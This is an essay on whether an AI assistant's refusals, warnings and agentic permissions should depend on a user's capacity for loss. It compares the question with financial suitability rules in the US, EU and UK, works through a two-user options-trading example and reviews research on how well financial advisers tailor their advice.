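# Should an AI Assistant's Permissions Depend on How Much Harm Its User Can Bear?

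## What would it mean to fit an AI assistant's permissions to what its user can afford to lose?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and can increasingly carry out tasks. It can harm its users, for example by giving a wrong answer about a drug or by making bad trades with someone's rent money. How bad the harm is depends partly on the user, since a financial loss that one person would barely notice could leave another without a home. Should an assistant refuse more, warn more, or do less for the people who would suffer most if things went wrong?

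Financial regulators have worked on a similar question for decades. In many countries, a firm that recommends or manages investments must fit them to the customer's needs, means and willingness to take risk, a duty called suitability. Regulators, courts and economists have examined how well this duty works, and their findings are useful evidence about what might happen if AI companies tried something similar.

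Those companies have meanwhile moved into personal finance. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that paying users in the United States could begin linking their financial accounts. It also reported that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics.

### What an assistant can vary

Refusal is the bluntest way to limit what an assistant does. Under OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for its models' behavior, models should obey users and developers except in specific categories, where they should either refuse or give a "safe completion", which means giving whatever help is safe and leaving out the rest.

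A warning leaves the decision with the user. The same document lists "providing users with the information they need", expressing uncertainty, and controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from an assistant's own mistakes. Warnings are easy to add, so it is tempting to attach them to everything.

Agentic permission lets the assistant act for the user, for example by spending, trading, sending or deleting. A loss can then occur without any further human decision, so a warning at the start may be the last chance to prevent it. Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported on Wallet, a feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases. Anthropic set a different limit that same month. Claude can read a user's linked bank and card accounts but cannot move or invest money, as Keverenge (2026) explained in *Anthropic rolls out Claude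 Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*.

Claude gives every subscriber who links an account the same read-only access, however much they own. The feature is open only to people on paid plans in the United States, but paying for a subscription doesn't show how much someone can afford to lose. Tailoring here means changing an assistant's answers, warnings or permissions because of facts about the individual user.

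### Four facts about Ana and Ben

Take two users. Ana has $3,000 in savings and Ben has $300,000. Each asks an assistant to put $2,000 into short-dated options and keep trading. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right, without the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date. If the market has not moved far enough by that date, the option expires worthless and the buyer loses everything paid for it. With short-dated options the date is days or weeks away. (Assume that the assistant only buys options. People who sell them can lose more than they put in.)

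The words "keep trading" make this a request for an agentic permission, because the assistant would reinvest the proceeds without asking again. An assistant that doesn't tailor its permissions to the user would treat Ana and Ben alike. One that does might trade for Ben but suggest a smaller sum to Ana, ask her to approve each trade, or decline her request.

The most obvious fact about Ana that could justify the difference is her capacity for loss, meaning how much money she can lose without a materially worse standard of living. *Assessing suitability* (2011), guidance from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, defined capacity for loss as "the customer's ability to absorb falls in the value of their investment". It said that if losing even part of the money would materially lower the customer's standard of living, firms should weigh that when they judge how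 much risk the customer is able to take. This wording comes from a consultation draft of January 2011, and the final version made only minor changes, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*.

Savings are only part of this capacity. RPC's *FSA suitability seminar* (2011), a law firm's account of an event where the regulator explained the guidance, records that the lead ombudsman for investments treated a customer's prospects of replacing losses as a key component. A 25-year-old with $3,000 and a steady salary can rebuild those savings after losing them, while a retired person with the same amount may never do so.

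Attitude to risk is how much risk a person is willing to take, which can differ from how much they can bear. Ana may enjoy a gamble that Ben would hate. Willingness can also exceed capacity for a systematic reason, because people who are short of money have a motive to gamble that comfortable people lack. At the same seminar, RPC reported, the FSA's head of conduct risk traced many recent problems to low interest rates, which had left clients chasing better returns. They wanted to take more risk but often were not able to. A firm that goes by willingness alone may therefore give the riskiest products to the customers who can least afford them. Another RPC commentary, *What is suitability?*, contrasted the risk customers say they want to bear with the risk they ought, objectively, to be advised to bear, and already raised concerns about paternalism.

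Knowledge is also separate from capacity for loss. Ana might be a former options trader who is now short of money, while Ben might have inherited his money last month and never bought a share. If Ben does not realise that an option can expire worthless, someone could explain it to him, but an explanation would not increase Ana's savings. *Assessing suitability*, a page for advisers from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, lists risk profile, capacity for loss, and knowledge and experience as separate items for a firm to find out.

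The broadest of the four facts is susceptibility to harm, which regulators discuss under the name of vulnerability. It covers any personal circumstances that make harm more likely, or worse when it comes. According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), a vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The guidance treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk, with four drivers:

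- health, including mental illness and addiction;
- life events, such as bereavement, divorce or the loss of a job;
- resilience, meaning the ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks;
- capability, which includes financial knowledge, literacy and digital skills.

This scheme lists low savings as a characteristic of vulnerability under resilience, alongside heavy debt, erratic income and low emotional resilience. Ana therefore has one of these characteristics, but Ben may have several. If his wife died in the spring and he has since begun to trade through the night, he is plausibly the one an assistant should worry about, and it could not tell this from his bank balance.

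The choice between these concepts greatly affects how many people an assistant would restrict. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024* (2025) found that in May 2024, 49% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, while 14% had low savings. An assistant that restricted everyone in the larger group would restrict about half of UK adults, most of whom might never need the protection. The FCA notes, on a page it last updated in July 2026, that not all customers with these characteristics will experience harm. Its guidance's stated aim is for vulnerable customers to get outcomes as good as everyone else's, which may require giving them more help and a slower pace rather than turning them away. The FCA also suggests that firms avoid using the word "vulnerable" when they speak to customers.

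These facts are easy to conflate, and firms have done so. The FSA described risk-profiling tools that combined a customer's attitude to risk, capacity for loss, age and investment period into a single output. The tools weighted these factors arbitrarily, and one answer could strongly affect the result. Some customers could not reach risk categories that might have suited them because they were under a certain age. The FSA preferred firms that assessed attitude and capacity separately, but its own count did not separate them. Of 366 files it had judged unsuitable, it counted 199 as failures to match the customer's "attitude to risk". Elsewhere in the same document, it used that term interchangeably with the risk a customer is "willing and able" to take. The figure therefore doesn't show how many customers disliked the risk and how many could not afford it.

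An AI assistant that reduced its user to one vulnerability score would risk the same problem. Ana's lack of savings is a reason to limit the sum at stake. If Ben is inexperienced, that is a reason to explain options to him. The assistant could not tell from a single score which of these to do.

### How much more the loss costs Ana

Capacity for loss at least allows some arithmetic. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more dollars that person already has. A standard way to write this down is logarithmic utility, in which a person with wealth *w* has well-being ln *w*, the natural logarithm of *w*. Losing an amount *L* then costs

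ln *w* − ln(*w* − *L*) = ln(*w* / (*w* − *L*)).

If the options expire worthless, Ana goes from $3,000 to $1,000 and Ben from $300,000 to $298,000:

- Ana: ln(3,000/1,000) = ln 3 = 1.099
- Ben: ln(300,000/298,000) = ln(300/298) = 0.0067

Losing $2,000 hurts Ana about 164 times as much as it hurts Ben. She loses two thirds of her savings and he loses two thirds of one percent of his, so her loss is 100 times his as a share of savings. The difference in harm is larger than that because each further dollar lost hurts more as her savings shrink.

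The ratio of their losses does not settle whether Ana or Ben should trade, because a gain would also mean more to Ana. Suppose the trade were a bet that either doubles the $2,000 or wipes it out. By the same formula, Ana should accept only if her chance of winning exceeds ln 3/ln 5, or about 68%, while Ben's must exceed 50.2%. A bet with a 55% chance of success would be sensible for Ben and a mistake for Ana, even if both understood it perfectly, so the case for tailoring permissions does not depend on users being foolish.

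However, the formula assumes that Ana and Ben have the same curve and that a unit of her well-being counts the same as a unit of his. It also treats savings as all of a person's means, and this assumption matters most. If each of them also expects future earnings worth $100,000 today, Ana's loss lowers her well-being by ln(103/101), or 0.0196, and Ben's lowers his by ln(400/398), or 0.0050. The ratio falls from 164 to about 4, which supports the ombudsman's interest in whether a customer could replace the money.

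The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If well-being is −1/*w* instead, a common choice for modelling more cautious people, the original ratio rises from 164 to 29,800. With logarithms, losing every dollar is infinitely bad, which cannot be right for someone with a job, a family or a welfare state behind them. The direction of the result is fairly safe, because under any such curve the loss is worse for Ana if she and Ben are otherwise alike. But its size varies too much to base a permission system on.

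### How far the comparison with finance goes

Suitability rules are a useful precedent because customers depend on advisers much as users depend on AI assistants. The customer bears the loss and relies on someone who has, or appears to have, better information. The adviser has to judge the customer's circumstances from a short conversation or a form, and the customer may slant the answers. At the 2011 seminar, RPC described the adviser's burden as making sure that clients were not simply saying, and hearing, what they wanted to. The same problem arises when a user asks a chatbot to endorse a plan they have already half made.

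The comparison is weakest in its scope. An investment adviser deals in money, which is easy to count, while an assistant covers every subject and can harm its user's health, privacy, legal position and emotional stability. Capacity for loss can be broadened into a capacity to bear harm, but most of that capacity can't be looked up like an account balance, and there is no reason to expect that a user who can bear one kind of harm can bear the others. Ben can easily absorb a $2,000 loss, but if an agent emails his psychiatric records to his employer, his $300,000 may not help him much, and his career may be more exposed than Ana's.

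An assistant's incentives also differ from a financial adviser's, though less than they once did. One reason to regulate investment advice is that a commission can reward the adviser for selling the wrong product. An assistant often earns no such commission, and Keverenge reported that Claude's finance feature carries no sponsored financial recommendations. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, with adults on its Free and Go plans in the United States (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By August the ads had reached Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries. OpenAI maintains that they do not change ChatGPT's answers. For personal finance, the company also plans to work with partners such as the software firm Intuit, so that a user could go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving the chat. That begins to look like a sales channel, regardless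 of who earns money from it.

Finally, an assistant usually knows little about its user. An investment adviser must gather the essential facts before recommending anything, whereas an assistant may have only a single sentence to go on. OpenAI published two sample ChatGPT answers to a request for a plan to save a bit more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT suggested canceling forgotten subscriptions, eating out less and automating a transfer, advice that would fit almost anyone, including both Ana and Ben. With linked accounts, it cited a salary of $110,000 and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks since February, then proposed a cap of $450 a month.

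Linked accounts only partly close the gap. ChatGPT can read balances, investments and debts, but only in accounts the user connects. Claude can read balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions, but not investment holdings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) noted. If Ben keeps $3,000 in the bank and the other $297,000 in shares, Claude will see the same savings for him as for Ana.

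## How do suitability rules turn facts about a customer into limits?

A human broker advising Ben would have to ask what he owned besides the $3,000 in his bank account, and the answer would help determine what the broker could recommend. Suitability rules turn facts about customers into limits in this way, but most of the limits restrict the firm rather than the customer.

### From knowing the customer to acting in their interest

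American brokers have worked under such duties since the 1930s. The New York Stock Exchange required its member firms to learn the essential facts about every customer, a duty known as "know your customer". This partly protected the firms, since a customer who could not pay put the broker at financial risk. The National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body that began policing brokers in 1939, added a requirement that recommendations be suitable for the customer. Its early rule required brokers to consider whatever facts the customer disclosed, so a broker who asked no questions had little information to consider.

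In 2007 the association merged with the exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers. FINRA's suitability rule, Rule 2111, took effect in 2012. According to FINRA's FAQ on the rule, brokers already had to seek facts about a customer's other holdings, finances, tax status and objectives, and the new rule added age, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance.

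Since June 2020, a stricter rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Regulation Best Interest, has governed most of the advice brokers give ordinary people. It applies when a broker recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to someone who will use the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The broker must act in that customer's best interest, may not put the firm's interests first, and must weigh costs as well as risks and rewards. The rule would cover a broker's recommendation to Ana or Ben about their own savings.

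FINRA's older rule, *2111. Suitability*, excludes every recommendation that Regulation Best Interest covers, so it applies only to institutions, such as pension funds, and to people who invest for a business. But the SEC gave the duty of care in Regulation Best Interest the same three parts, with "best interest" in place of "suitable", so the older, shorter rule is still a good guide to how a broker must reason about Ana.

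### What Rule 2111 requires

A broker starts from the customer's investment profile, which consists of the nine facts in FINRA's list plus anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. The broker must make a reasonable effort to obtain and analyze all nine, unless there is a documented reason why one is irrelevant. Asking the customer is usually enough, and FINRA lets brokers rely on the answers unless there are "red flags", such as signs that the broker's questions were confusing or clear signs that the customer's mental capacity has declined.

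The profile mixes attitude to risk with capacity for loss. FINRA explains risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness to lose" some or all of an investment, and these are the two things on which Ana and Ben differ most. A careful broker can still separate them, because the profile lists financial situation and liquidity needs as separate items.

The rule imposes three obligations. The first, reasonable-basis suitability, requires the broker to understand a product's risks and rewards well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends an option without understanding it breaks the rule even if the customer makes money.

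Customer-specific suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits this customer, given the customer's investment profile. Short-dated options might pass the reasonable-basis test, since some investors have good uses for them, and still be unsuitable for Ana. An institution, unlike an ordinary customer, can release the broker from this obligation by stating that it exercises its own judgment, provided the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate the risks.

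Quantitative suitability requires that the number of recommended trades not be excessive, even if each trade would be suitable alone. FINRA sets no single test, but it names useful measures, including the turnover rate (a year's purchases divided by the average value of the account) and the cost-equity ratio (a year's trading costs divided by the same average).

These measures show what "keep trading" could do to Ana. Suppose that she and Ben each hold all their savings in a brokerage account, and that a broker buys and sells $2,000 of options for each of them every week. Suppose also that fees, and the gap between buying and selling prices, consume 2% of each round trip. A year of trading then costs 52 × $40 = $2,080. If the account balances stay roughly level:

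- Ana: $2,080/$3,000 = 69%, with a turnover rate of about 35
- Ben: $2,080/$300,000 = 0.7%, with a turnover rate of about 0.35

Ana's account would have to earn 69% a year just to cover its costs. In disciplinary cases, a cost-equity ratio above 20% or a turnover rate above six has often counted as a sign of excessive trading, so the same trades could be a violation in her account and unremarkable in his. This limit depends on the customer's means and needs no theory of well-being. FINRA's *Suitability*, a summary page, still limits the duty to brokers who control an account, formally or in practice, but the current text of the rule has no such condition.

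Rule 2111 also bars a broker from recommending a purchase, or a continuing series of purchases, without good reason to think the customer has the "financial ability to meet" the commitment. On its plain wording, this requirement is narrower than capacity for loss. Ana has $3,000, so she can meet a $2,000 commitment even though losing the money would hurt her badly. The requirement would rule out a plan that needed $2,000 from her every month, but a broker would have to rely on the customer-specific obligation to rule out a single $2,000 trade.

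Finally, a broker cannot disclaim any of these responsibilities. A broker who recommended the options to Ana and added "this is not financial advice" would still owe her the same duty.

### The European scheme

The European Union's main law on investment services, known as MiFID II, has a different test for each kind of service. When a firm gives personal advice or manages a client's portfolio, it must assess suitability. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which fills in the details of the law, sets three conditions for each transaction:

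- it meets the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance;
- the client is financially able to bear the risks;
- the client has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks.

A transaction must meet all three conditions, so Ana's enthusiasm and expertise could not make up for her lack of savings. This improves on the British risk-profiling tools that blended such facts into one score. The condition about bearing risks is also closer to capacity for loss than FINRA's "financial ability" is. To apply it, a firm asks, where relevant, about income, assets and regular commitments. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, adds circumstances that a bank balance doesn't show, such as job security, a new child or a planned house purchase.

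A European firm must not recommend anything if it doesn't get the information it needs or if nothing it offers is suitable. FINRA forbids American brokers to assume facts that a customer has declined to give, but they may still make a recommendation if the remaining facts provide a reasonable basis. If Ana refused to discuss her finances, a European adviser couldn't recommend anything, while an American broker might still be able to recommend something very safe.

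A firm that gives advice through software is still fully responsible for the suitability assessment under the European Commission's regulation. ESMA also expects firms to tell users of automated advice how much humans are involved and whether the advice may be based only on answers to an online questionnaire.

#### When the customer wants no advice

If a customer asks for a complex product without advice, the firm applies the appropriateness test, which covers only whether the customer understands the risks. According to ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022), firms should base this test only on the customer's knowledge and experience. They should leave out any facts about the customer's finances that they collected for other purposes, and avoid giving customers the impression that those facts affect the result.

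ESMA wants the test to measure real knowledge, for instance through multiple-choice questions about how a product behaves, rather than just asking customers to tick the products they understand. To stop people from guessing until they pass, a firm could limit the number of attempts, change the questions or impose a waiting period.

A customer who fails the test or leaves too many questions unanswered gets a warning. The warning has to be definite: ESMA considers "may not be appropriate" too vague, because it is unlikely to make the customer sufficiently aware of the danger. The customer can usually proceed after the warning. ESMA tells firms to track how often customers do so. This is a sensible check, because a warning that almost everyone clicks through is probably not working.

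Suppose again that Ana is a former options trader and Ben is a recent heir who has never invested. If each of them orders $2,000 of options, under the test Ben gets a warning and Ana doesn't, even though she is less able to afford the loss.

ESMA seems to have noticed this gap. Its *MiFID II Supervisory briefing* (2019) lists questions that national supervisors might ask firms. One is whether a firm that knows a client may be vulnerable, because of age or finances, considers the client's best interest before letting them go ahead with a speculative product after a warning. Others are whether the firm has ever refused such a client and whether it limits the sum or the borrowing involved. But the briefing is not binding and leaves the decision to the firm.

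A customer may face no test when buying simple products. This "execution-only" route is open when the customer takes the initiative, the product counts as "non-complex", and the firm has made clear that it will not assess whether the product is appropriate. Ordinary listed shares count as non-complex automatically. Other products must meet criteria that include regular chances to sell at public prices, no liability beyond the purchase price, and information that an average customer could understand. Options fail because they are derivatives, meaning their value depends on the price of something else.

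"Non-complex" products can still be risky. Ana could put all $3,000 into the shares of one struggling company without answering any questions. ESMA's *Report on Call for Evidence on the retail investor journey* (2026) summarizes 96 responses from firms, consumer groups and others. A few industry respondents complained that the appropriateness test ignores the rest of a client's portfolio. Respondents also doubted that correct answers to individual questions prove real understanding.

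The same report describes a newer service that rounds up a customer's card payments and automatically invests the difference in funds. An AI assistant could easily do the same. Some consumer and trade associations liked the service as a way to start investing. But consumer groups worried that it falls into a gap between payment rules and investment rules, and that customers may not know what they are buying. One group added that a customer with an overdraft costing 10% or more would do better to pay that down first. Neither the appropriateness test nor the execution-only route would reveal the overdraft.

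A reform of these rules has stalled. FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers* reported a provisional agreement under which advisers would base their assessments on "proportionate and necessary" information, including a client's ability to bear losses. The underlying proposal would have amended MiFID II, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. But the Parliament voted the agreement down in November 2026, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from its research service, EPRS, and the matter passed to the Council, which represents the member states. The existing tests therefore still apply.

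### Limiting a recommendation and limiting an instruction

A suitability duty arises when a firm recommends a trade or decides on one itself. If Ana phones a US broker unprompted and orders shares in a carmaker, neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest applies, because nobody recommended the trade. This is true even if the order would use up most of her savings.

The financial rules are a good precedent for fitting an AI assistant's recommendations, and the actions it takes at its own discretion, to the losses its user can bear, but a much weaker one for refusing a precise, lawful instruction because the user is poor.

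Regulators look at what the firm did to decide whether it recommended a trade or the customer initiated it. A broker can explain diversification or the historical returns on shares and bonds without triggering FINRA's suitability rule, as long as the explanation does not amount to recommending a particular security. If a broker trades for a customer without telling them, FINRA treats the trade as an implicit recommendation. ESMA makes clear that European firms cannot treat an order as execution-only if the customer placed it in response to a personalized message from the firm.

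Ana's request, "Put $2,000 into short-dated options and keep trading", is only partly an instruction. She has chosen the sum and the type of product, but the assistant would choose the company, the price, the expiry date and when to buy, and would then choose again with whatever money was left. A human broker who did this would be exercising discretion. In Europe, it would look very much like portfolio management, for which the firm must assess suitability in full. If Ana instead named one contract and the most she would pay for it, the assistant would have almost nothing left to decide.

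The same distinction applies outside finance. "Delete every email from this sender" is an instruction, while "clean up my inbox" leaves the assistant to judge which messages the user can do without. If the assistant deletes the only copy of a tenancy agreement in the second case, the error is the assistant's. There is therefore a stronger case for considering the user's circumstances when the request is vaguer.

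Conversation makes it harder to separate a recommendation from a customer's own instruction. Suppose Ana asks whether a certain option looks promising, the assistant says yes, and she tells it to buy. Her last message is a precise instruction, but the idea came partly from the assistant. Under the brokers' rules, a recommendation still counts as one when the customer then places the order. An assistant that followed the same principle would have to remember what it had suggested, perhaps weeks earlier and in a different chat. If it considered only the final message, it could advise Ana badly and then carry out her order as if the idea had been hers alone.

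Firms also have a reason to describe their services as unadvised, since they then have fewer duties. ESMA suggests that supervisors ask what safeguards stop a firm from inadvertently giving advice without assessing suitability. An AI company would be similarly tempted to call its product a tool for carrying out users' wishes.

### Tools that reach the customer's own orders

Some American rules go further and restrict trades that customers choose for themselves. Under FINRA Rule 2360, for example, a firm must approve a customer's account before the customer can trade options, with or without advice. The firm has to seek information about the customer's objectives, employment, income, net worth, liquid net worth (the part they could quickly turn into cash), age, dependents and investment experience. A qualified supervisor then approves or rejects the account.

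Brokers approve customers for particular kinds of trading, usually arranged in numbered levels by industry convention. A low level might let customers sell options against shares they already own, and a higher one might let them buy options. The highest typically allows "uncovered" selling, in which customers promise to deliver shares they do not own and the possible loss has no upper limit. Rule 2360 requires firms to set written criteria and a minimum account balance for uncovered selling, but it sets no minimum wealth for buying options. Each firm decides whether Ana's $3,000 is enough, and two careful firms could disagree.

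This kind of suitability check is the closest financial precedent for making an AI agent's permissions depend on its user. The firm assesses the customer's finances and knowledge together, before any loss, and grants some powers without granting all of them. But the check relies heavily on self-certification, because much of the information comes from the customer. This weakness became important in the case of the trading app Robinhood.

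Since 2018, Rule 4512 has required brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted adult they may contact about a customer's account. The firm can call this person if it suspects financial exploitation, or to check on the customer's health or whereabouts. The customer can decline to name anyone and still open the account. Naming someone means giving up some privacy, but the customer keeps control of the account because the trusted contact cannot place or block trades.

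Under Rule 2165, a firm may also place a temporary hold on a transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult whose mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The rule originally covered withdrawals, and since 2022 it has also covered securities trades. The firm must begin an internal review immediately. A hold can last up to 15 business days, or up to 55 if the review supports the firm's suspicion and the firm has reported the matter to the authorities.

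FINRA wants to expand these powers. In August, Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* that FINRA was proposing to add a 10-day delay for suspected fraud and nearly triple the maximum hold for exploited older investors.

A hold is milder than a refusal because it expires. Rule 2165 lets a broker place one only if the customer is eligible because of age or impairment and there is evidence to suspect that somebody else is exploiting them. If Ben has been trading through the night since his wife died, his broker may worry about him, but bad trades that are his own idea do not justify a hold. An assistant that delayed every large payment by users over 65 would go beyond what the rule allows brokers to do.

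The table below lists a possible counterpart in an AI assistant for each tool. Ana is the former options trader with $3,000, and Ben is the recent heir with $300,000 and no experience.

| Tool in finance | Assistant's counterpart | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-specific suitability | Ask about means, aims and knowledge before recommending a trade or choosing one | The assistant suggests a much smaller sum, or no options | It explains options and recommends none until he understands them |
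| Quantitative suitability | Cap the yearly cost of trades that the assistant chooses | Weekly $2,000 trades would cost 69% of her savings, so it trades far less | The same trades would cost 0.7%, so the cap has no effect |
| No advice without the necessary facts (EU) | Give only general information until the user answers | If she won't discuss her savings, it describes options but recommends none | The same |
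| Appropriateness test (EU) | Give a short quiz, then a warning that the user can override | She passes and sees no warning | He fails, sees a warning and may proceed |
| Execution-only route (EU) | Carry out a precise, unprompted order for a simple product | It buys the listed shares she names | The same |
| Options approval (Rule 2360) | Require permission before any options trade, including one the user specifies | It may refuse because of her savings, or allow only small purchases | It may refuse until he has learned more, or allow only purchases |
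| Trusted contact (Rule 4512) | Let the user name someone whom the assistant may alert | She may name a friend or decline | It can tell his sister if it suspects exploitation, but she cannot block his trades |
| Temporary hold (Rule 2165) | Delay a transaction when there are signs of exploitation | Her own risky trade is no reason for a delay | If he is eligible, a stranger pressing him to send $50,000 is a reason, but trading at night is not |

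## Did advice given under these rules fit the customer?

An adviser can ask Ana every question on the form and still recommend what they recommend to everyone else. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare many clients' answers with the investments they ended up holding. The best evidence of this kind comes from Canada.

### Client traits and adviser habits in Canada

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) uses records from four large financial firms on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. The advisers sold mutual funds and could not sell individual shares or options. The law required their recommendations to suit each client's goals and risk tolerance. When they took on a client, they recorded the client's risk tolerance, investment horizon, financial knowledge, income and net worth on a "Know Your Client" form.

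The researchers measured how much of each client's portfolio was in shares. On average, the answers on the form mattered. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% in shares, and the most risk-tolerant held about 80%. But individual clients were often far from these averages. All the recorded traits together, including age and occupation, explained only 12% of the variation in share holdings between clients. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and traits and adviser together explained 30%.

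The choice of adviser made a large practical difference. An adviser at the 75th percentile of risk-taking put 20 percentage points more of a client's portfolio in stocks than an adviser at the 25th percentile did for a client with the same recorded traits. For Ben's $300,000, that is an extra $60,000 in stocks. If share prices fell by 40% and his other investments held their value, Ben would lose $24,000 more with the adviser who took more risk.

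The facts closest to capacity for loss had very little influence on how much clients held in shares. Foerster and colleagues drew the main results of their 2014 working paper from 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients at three of the firms. After controlling for other traits, they found that the portion in shares was essentially the same at every level of income and rose only slightly with wealth. Self-employed clients held slightly more in shares than other clients, although their incomes are usually less steady.

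Age also made less difference than one might expect. The portion of clients' money in shares peaked at about 75% before age 40 and fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points as they approached retirement. Life cycle funds, or target-date funds, automatically move investors' money out of shares as a chosen retirement date approaches. The Canadian life cycle funds used for comparison went from 85% in shares to 40%. Older clients, who had the least time to earn back a loss, therefore took much more risk with an adviser than they would have in a fund that adjusts only for age.

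To test whether cautious people choose cautious advisers, the researchers looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. The researchers also fitted a model with a separate term for each client, which captures everything lasting about that person, whether or not it appears on a form. This model explained 31% of the variation in the switchers' new investments. Adding a term for each adviser raised the figure to 47%.

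The client terms added about as much as the adviser terms did, so some lasting differences between clients affected their portfolios without appearing on the forms. For example, an adviser may remember that a client has a sick parent to support. Advisers probably tailored portfolios more than the 12% figure suggests, but their own habits still had a large effect.

Those habits showed up in the advisers' personal accounts. More than half of the advisers kept investments at their own firm, where the researchers could see them. For every extra 10 percentage points an adviser personally held in shares, their clients held about 2.5 points more, after controlling for the clients' traits.

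According to the 2017 paper, clients paid 2.5% of their assets a year for this advice, 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for life cycle funds. On $300,000, the difference is $4,500 a year.

Still, some clients might have done worse without an adviser. The 2014 paper used a change in Canadian licensing rules, which reduced the supply of advisers outside Quebec, to estimate advisers' effect on households. It estimated that having an adviser raised the proportion of a household's portfolio in shares by 30 percentage points. If shares return 6% a year more than safe assets, this adds 1.8 percentage points to the portfolio's annual return, but the extra fees took nearly all of that gain.

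### Bad incentives or sincere mistakes?

Commissions are the most obvious possible cause of unsuitable advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors, posing as ordinary customers, to financial advisers in the United States. Some auditors said they held all their savings in their employer's stock, a problem an adviser could fix while earning fees. Others said they chased returns by moving money into whichever funds had recently done best, which hurts the customer but generates fees for as long as it continues. A third group said they already had a diversified portfolio of index funds, which track the market cheaply, so an adviser had little to improve.

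Advisers corrected customers' mistakes when it paid them to. They moved customers out of the employer's stock, but they encouraged those who were chasing returns. They also tried to move the customers with index funds into actively managed funds, which charge more because their managers try to beat the market. This last result is hard to see as tailoring, since those customers had started with a good portfolio.

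Reuter and Schoar (2024) review other evidence of such conflicts in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*. At one Swiss bank, trades that advisers suggested did worse than trades the same clients thought of themselves. A second study of the bank found that the advised trades were more profitable for the bank.

But advisers who knew they were selling bad products should have avoided buying them for themselves. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, checked this with data on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two Canadian firms. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive, actively managed funds for themselves, just as they did for their clients. The funds' annual expenses averaged 2.44% in the advisers' own portfolios and 2.35% in their clients'. After fees and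 an adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they could have expected from the market.

The advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry and had no clients, which suggests they hadn't held bad funds just to reassure clients. Pressure from head office doesn't seem to explain much either. In a 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that client traits explained 1.0% of the variation in return-chasing. Adding the firm raised this to 1.1%, while adding the individual adviser raised it to 16.5%.

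This is good evidence that many advisers were sincere, but it doesn't show that commissions are harmless. Comparing advisers with one another can't detect a bias they all share, and commissions may attract people who already believe in expensive funds. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), also found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Still, if an adviser sincerely believes in a bad product, banning the commission will not change the advice.

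Reuter and Schoar add the more mundane explanation that good advice takes time. The median client in the Canadian working paper had an account of about C$27,000. An adviser paid 1% of that each year would get C$270, which doesn't cover many hours of thinking about one person's circumstances.

### What British regulators found in the files

Someone has to read the files to find out whether an adviser had a good reason for a recommendation, because portfolio data can't show it. The 366 files the FSA judged unsuitable, 199 of which failed on risk, came from its reviews between 2008 and 2010. Most firms considered the customer's attitude to risk, but many did not properly consider capacity for loss. Some did not consider whether the customer should pay off debts first.

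All 366 files had already failed, so the 54% figure describes what was wrong with bad advice and doesn't measure how common bad advice was. The files also didn't represent the whole market. In some cases the FSA was focusing on higher-risk firms, and some files came from its investigations of particular problems, such as pension switching and investments backed by Lehman Brothers, the American bank that collapsed in 2008.

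A later and much broader FCA review had better results. The FCA judged 93.1% of 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms to be suitable, according to Ellis, in *Larger, restricted and AR firms more consistent on suitability*. It was more critical of firms that manage portfolios for wealthier clients. Miller, in *FCA finds 60% of wealth managers' portfolios close to unsuitable*, reported that many of these firms still had to make substantial improvements in how they gathered, recorded and updated customer information.

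The 93% suitability rate and the Canadian data, which suggest that advisers tailor little, come from different countries and also reflect different standards. A regulator checks whether a recommendation was acceptable for the customer, and usually a range of portfolios would be. If anything from 50% to 80% in shares would be defensible for Ben, an adviser who puts every client at 65% would pass the check for Ben and everyone like him. Suitability rules may therefore be reasonably good at preventing bad matches while doing little to produce close ones.

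The FCA's *Retirement income advice thematic review* (2024) looked at advice to people starting to live off their pension savings, many of whom could not replace money they lost. The FCA requested files from 24 firms, and 10 of the files lacked key documents. Of the 67 files it could review, it found the advice suitable in 45, had concerns about 7, and could not fully assess 15 because important information was missing.

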